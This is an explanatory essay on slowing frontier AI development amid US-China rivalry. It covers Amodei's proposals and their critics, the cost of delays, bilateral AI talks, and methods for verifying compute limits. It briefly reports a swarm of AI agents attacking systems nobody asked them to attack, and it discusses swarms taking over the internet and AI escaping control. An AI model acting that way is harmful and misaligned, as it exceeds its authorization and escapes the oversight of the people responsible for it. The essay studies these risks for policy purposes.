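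Dario Amodei has long cited the race to argue for chip controls, so his call for slower development is a test of whether someone can take China seriously and still favour restraint. On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The announcement had 172 million views within about a week, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026).

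Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after the resignation and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that progress had become drastically faster since the summer because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked machines.

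He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

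Amodei answered the objection that a slowdown would help China by pairing it with tougher controls. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that he asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. If the controls held China back, American companies could slow down without losing their lead.

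In his November 30 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a general duty to pace the frontier. He rejected a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment projects. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research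 on making AI more capable.

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. But he puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The United States could therefore gain that time and stay ahead only if China slowed down too, or if chip controls greatly lengthened the lead.

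Some critics think Amodei should have followed this reasoning further. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He wants a pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, followed by a determined attempt to negotiate. He would resume development only if China insisted on racing, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

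Others object to Amodei's part in the decision. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks an industry in that position should not regulate itself. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya suspects that Amodei wants to consolidate control over AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026). A law that made every developer slow down would protect whichever company was ahead, but Anthropic's decision to delay its own model while its rivals carried on does not fit that motive well.

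A third group considers the plan too hostile to China. China's commerce ministry likened it to a Cold War script, and Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, makes much the same accusation. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh those, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

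The race argument also discourages caution in China. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own skills within a year. He writes that he keeps working because other companies would build the same models if he stopped, and because he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI cheaply with everyone. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

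### How much speed would safety rules cost?

SB 53 probably costs a frontier developer very little, since a company that spends billions of dollars on computing can afford a few people to write a safety plan. The law's opponents have a point about whom it affects. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would include Grok 4 but not Qwen3-Max, if Luong's figures are right. But since 2023 Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the state before offering a chatbot to the public, though officials check mainly for forbidden content.

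A longer delay matters more, especially if the lead is short. This table shows the largest share of the American lead that each of two delays could use up, assuming the delay held back all American progress for its full length.

| Delay | Four-month lead | Eight-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, the period for government access to a model before release | 25% | 12% | 8% |
| Six weeks, Anthropic's pretraining delay | 34% | 17% | 12% |

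Losing a quarter or a third of the lead would be serious, but the actual loss is almost certainly smaller. A test before release delays customers' access, while the developer can keep working on the next model. If every release comes 30 days late, the delays don't add up, and the whole schedule moves back by only 30 days. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during its delay, and its competitors did not stop. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

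Some delays could even protect the lead. Suppose a thief who copied a new model's weights would erase a six-month lead. Spending six weeks on security would then be worthwhile if it cut the chance of theft by about 23 percentage points, even if it shortened the lead by the full six weeks. If the delay shortened the lead by only two or three days, a cut of less than two points would be enough.

The case for hurrying is strongest if AI systems start to do most AI research. If a new model makes research 20% faster, a company that waits 14 days to use it loses just under three days of work at the old pace. If the model triples the speed, the company loses 28 days. Even a short delay would then lose a lot of work, but developers in that situation would also have the least time to notice that a system was escaping their control.

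Rules that slow research permanently differ from a single delay because the lost time keeps growing. If China kept its present pace and a law slowed American progress by 10%, the United States would lose a little over a month each year, and a six-month lead would last five years. A law that halved the pace of American progress would use up the same lead in one year.

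## Whether the two governments could agree on limits

The United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down if China slowed down too. By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to discuss the risks of AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to the US government, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. They had not agreed to limit what anyone may build.

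### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to them. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to lead on governance. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

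Biden and Xi agreed on one point in Lima that November, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". American policy already required this, but China had suspended nuclear arms control talks four months earlier over American arms sales to Taiwan, so even a limited agreement was progress. The statement isn't binding and doesn't define control. An officer with three minutes to approve a launch that a computer recommends would arguably satisfy it. Still, neither government wants software to start a nuclear war, so each has a reason to keep the promise even if it can't verify that the other is doing so.

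Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in 2026 before their September summit but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Officials held a first AI dialogue that September as part of the trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Handling AI within trade negotiations gives it the attention of senior officials, but also makes it easier for either side to trade a safety measure for lower tariffs or more chips.

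At their Washington summit later that month, the two presidents set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed that their governments would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House did not define an incident. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". But *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the announcement from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The difference is harmless in this agreement, but a treaty would need definitions that both governments use.

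Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later, after the presidents had met again in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement goes further than the Lima statement because it covers conventional war. However, "major" and "involved" are open to interpretation. For example, a commander could satisfy the wording by approving a drone swarm's mission once and then letting the swarm choose a thousand targets.

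The Shenzhen meeting also showed how far apart the presidents were on rules for developers. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In a November 24 opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri described the next round of the AI dialogue as still planned for that month. Neither government is known to have announced any results from it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

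### Warnings about incidents

If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American lab and attacked Chinese banks, Beijing would have to decide whether the American government had sent it. A quick call with technical details might prevent retaliation, so Washington would have a strong reason to make one. The incident channel therefore needs less trust than a limit on development would. But it works only if the lab notices the escape and tells its government, and the government is willing to admit an embarrassing failure.

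Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke with someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side for its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The article lists questions the two governments still have to settle, including which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. It also calls for shared definitions of serious risk and for more countries to have a say. In the article, California state senator Jerry McNerney says California could start cooperating while Washington moved more slowly. The state could compare testing rules with Chinese regulators, but it could not make commitments on the Pentagon's behalf.

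Abiri points out that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. He proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The two governments could compare their tests without letting foreign inspectors into any lab. But a test before release would not restrict how a developer uses a model inside the company, where automated AI research would take place.

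### What a limit would apply to

A cap on training compute would be difficult to keep useful because training methods improve. Suppose a treaty limits each training run to 10²⁷ operations, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. After four years, a legal run could achieve what would take about 8 × 10²⁸ operations today. The two governments would have to lower the cap by two-thirds each year to keep the ability of the largest legal runs constant, and smaller runs are easier to hide. Developers can also get more out of a finished model by giving it more time to reason, which a cap on training does not limit.

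A ban on fully automated AI research would address the danger more directly. But inspectors, like spies under MAIM, would struggle to tell when a lab had fully automated its research, and staff could easily mislead them.

The two countries could instead limit the number of chips in any one place. This would also restrict ordinary commercial uses, but it would give more warning if a country left the agreement. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If it could use a tenth of them for one training run, it could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about seven weeks. A treaty that capped training runs but allowed big clusters would therefore give other countries little time to respond once a government decided to break it.

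### How each side could check

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) separates methods a state can use alone, such as satellites and spies, from those that need access to the other side's sites or special features in its chips. The difficulty of verification depends on how small a hidden project could be and still be useful. An H100 chip running at 40% of its maximum speed does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day and needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling.

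| H100s at a hidden site | Power needed | Time for a run of 10²⁶ operations | Time for a run of Grok 4's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 megawatts | 8 years | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 15 megawatts | 9 to 10 months | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 150 megawatts | 1 month | 5 months |

An agreement could require each government to declare its large data centres, the chips in them and their main uses. Inspectors could compare the list with other evidence, and any large site missing from it would be a violation, whatever its use. A government could cheat by leaving out a site or by lying about the work at a declared one.

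A 150-megawatt site needs heavy electrical equipment and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Its power use would also appear in electricity records unless it had its own power plant. A 15-megawatt site is far easier to hide because a large factory can use that much power. The operator could build the site next to a steelworks or split it between several towns. If better algorithms cut the compute needed tenfold, a cheater could use the 10,000-chip site to match the original Grok 4 run in about five months instead of four years.

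To track advanced chips, inspectors could record each new one at the few factories that make them. They could also check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a signal from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. A cheater could try to copy the secret key that identifies the chip, or could disconnect the chip, in which case inspectors would know it was missing but not where it had gone.

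Tracking works much better for future chips than for existing ones. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, and the difference would fill about 130 hidden sites of 10,000 chips each. Inspectors would also need access to the factories that make Huawei's chips. Beijing would have to accept tracking features in American chips, although it already suspects that Nvidia's chips contain security risks.

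In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and rerun small parts of the declared training to see whether the results matched. If a developer used 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But this sampling would not cover undeclared chips. Training reasoning models can also look much like serving customers, because it involves generating a huge number of answers.

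Whistleblowers can reveal things that machines cannot detect, such as the purpose of a project or an order to deceive inspectors. If each of 50 staff who understood a secret project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one did would be about 39%. With 1,000 such people, it would be almost certain. A government could keep that number small by telling most staff nothing about the treaty or the other teams' work, and it could threaten informants with prison. Both countries already punish people who reveal state secrets, so a treaty would need to protect anyone who talked to inspectors and perhaps offer them asylum.

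The methods are more useful together, because a government that hides a site from satellites still has to obtain its chips and keep its staff quiet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND report by Baker and colleagues (2025), finds that states could eventually use six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. But many of the necessary technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested against cheaters. In a trust dilemma, imperfect checks can be enough for governments that fear losing control of AI, but less fearful governments would need better ones.

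### Inspectors and secrets

To check a data centre properly, inspectors might need to see its chips, its software and some of the work it is doing. The same access could help them steal a model or plan an attack. A government considering sabotage could also use a list of declared data centres to choose targets. In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this problem prevents many agreements, because a state will refuse inspections that make it too vulnerable and its rival will refuse a treaty without adequate inspections.

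The United States and the Soviet Union found a partial solution in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American inspectors spent 13 years outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, where they could check large containers leaving the plant and use X-ray equipment to look for a banned missile. They did not need to learn how the Soviets built the permitted missiles. The Americans accepted Soviet inspectors outside a factory in Utah.

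AI inspectors could do something similar with digital fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone alters the file they come from. A developer could give inspectors a model's fingerprint without giving them the model, then let them check the model on a computer that both sides had examined and that could send out only a yes or no. This is harder than X-raying a container because AI secrets are easier to take than a missile. A model's weights fit on portable drives, and an important idea about training may fit in a sentence. American labs already accuse Chinese companies of copying their models, so the labs would want very strong evidence that such a system worked.

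### Would China keep an agreement?

Sceptics have reasons to doubt Chinese promises. In 2015, Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support cyber theft of commercial secrets. Chinese intrusions seemed to decline at first, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. China also bought less than 60% of the American goods and services it had promised to in the 2020 trade deal, according to the economist Chad Bown. In September 2026, about two weeks before the Washington summit, American agencies assessed that Beijing probably knew about large campaigns to distil American models.

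These cases are strong evidence against relying on an unverified promise not to build superintelligence, but weaker evidence against an agreement with inspectors, because the cyber agreement had none and the trade deal failed publicly. China can also point to the United States leaving the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, while international inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying with its main limits. Beijing would have to consider whether the next president would honour an agreement on AI.

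The sceptics' second argument is that talks mainly help whichever side is behind. If both countries stopped at the same level of ability, the United States would get there first and China would arrive perhaps four to eight months later. The American lead at the frontier would then disappear, although the United States would still have far more chips to run its models. China could also ask for looser export controls in return for signing, and use the extra chips to catch up sooner.

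This is a real disadvantage, but getting China to stop requires it, and whether the exchange is worthwhile depends mainly on how likely loss of control is. The limits do not have to be equal. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. But Japan came to resent this ratio and announced its withdrawal in 1934, so a treaty that kept China permanently behind might not last.

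Sceptics also see China's diplomacy on AI governance as a bid for influence. China launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and in 2025 proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. It presents itself as a partner for developing countries that feel excluded from American-led groups. In September 2026, Xinhua quoted the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying the UN should play the central role. A commentary by China Economic Net welcomed the new dialogue with Washington and criticised countries that build technology and trade barriers, which is how Beijing describes American export controls.

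China has also been selective about which international statements on AI it supports. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, but in 2024 it declined to endorse a non-binding document on military AI that about 60 countries supported in Seoul. Influence is surely part of its purpose, but a government can also want protection from runaway AI, just as the United States promotes its own companies while raising real security concerns. Detailed proposals would be a better test of Beijing's intentions than its speeches. If China offered to let foreigners inspect Huawei's factories, for example, it would be giving up something valuable.

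Those who favour talks point out that hostile states have agreed to limits before. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while each had thousands of nuclear weapons ready to use against the other. Neither relied on the other's good faith. When the Soviets built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defence, American satellites found it in 1983, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation and dismantled the radar.

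The 1972 ban on biological weapons shows how an agreement on limits can fail. It had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from defectors, starting with the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. An AI project is harder to spot than a radar because, as with a biological weapons laboratory, the building may look ordinary while forbidden work goes on inside. Unlike the laboratory, though, an AI project needs a large number of chips that only a few factories can make.

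Fear of losing control of AI could give both governments a reason to comply with limits, which makes AI different from most weapons. Soviet leaders in 1972 could expect secret biological weapons to serve them, but a government that secretly builds a superintelligence it can't control endangers itself. Xi told Trump in September that AI must always remain under human control, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). But Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries' belief in AI's value for competition made aggressive joint action very difficult. So far, the evidence that the two governments share this fear consists mostly of statements, and both continue to support faster AI development.

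### Agreements among more countries

Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The G20 has an advantage over a club of allies because it includes both the United States and China. But it usually works by consensus, and Stan reports that Washington has asked it not to govern AI. Britain has also put international principles ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, so it cannot yet offer other countries a working example.

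The United States and China did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, and neither did Google or Meta. Six countries and ten companies signed it on November 9, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The text has no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. If the companies that signed published their test results, their signatures could still be useful, because customers and governments could more easily demand the same from Google and Meta.

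On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The UN can bring in countries that the risks affect but that build no frontier models. It cannot make the United States or China admit inspectors, and both hold a veto in the Security Council. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the Washington summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan.

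China prefers to work through the UN and Washington refuses to, so the most promising work could be directly between the two governments. Most frontier developers are in these two countries, and a successful test of one inspection method at a data centre in each country would be more useful than another declaration. An agreement on tracking chips would also need Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan, and probably the Southeast Asian countries where Chinese companies rent computing power.

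### Building AGI together

Governments could also build AGI jointly. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single secure institution to develop the most advanced AI, with a global moratorium on such development by anyone else. This would be a very strong form of state-backed development, but unlike with an American Manhattan Project, no one country would own the result.

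Such a project would reduce the incentive to race only if the main rivals joined it. Forethought has studied the example of Intelsat, the satellite communications consortium that the United States and its allies founded in 1964. The United States began with a majority share and gave up some of its control as other countries joined. The Soviet Union stayed out and helped found a rival network, Intersputnik. Intersputnik did little harm, but a second AGI project would restart the race. Beijing might see an AGI project run by the United States and its allies as worse than a purely American one, because it would have more money, chips and intelligence agencies behind it.

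If China joined, each country would have less reason to sabotage the project, since it would own part of the result and its scientists could see what was happening. But the members would have to agree on who could use the system and for what. A majority might vote to use it against one member, while giving each member a veto might prevent action in an emergency. They would also need safeguards against one country's engineers giving the model a secret loyalty. The joint project would be a new target for theft, and every member would have people inside it.

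A joint project would still need the same checks as a limit, because any member could copy its work and continue alone in secret. In 1946, the United States ran into this problem when it offered to put atomic energy under an international authority. Under the Baruch Plan, Washington would give up its bombs only after a system of inspection and control was in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto over punishments. The plan failed, and Moscow tested its own bomb three years later. Members of a joint AI project would probably have a similar dispute over who had to hand over models, chips and researchers first.

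Science projects show that rivals can work together when the military stakes are lower. The United States, China and Russia all belong to ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, whose partners signed their agreement in 2006 and now plan to start research operations in 2034. An AGI project that moved at that pace would be of little use to anyone trying to build AGI first, but it might serve people who want a long delay well, provided that nobody else was building AGI in the meantime.
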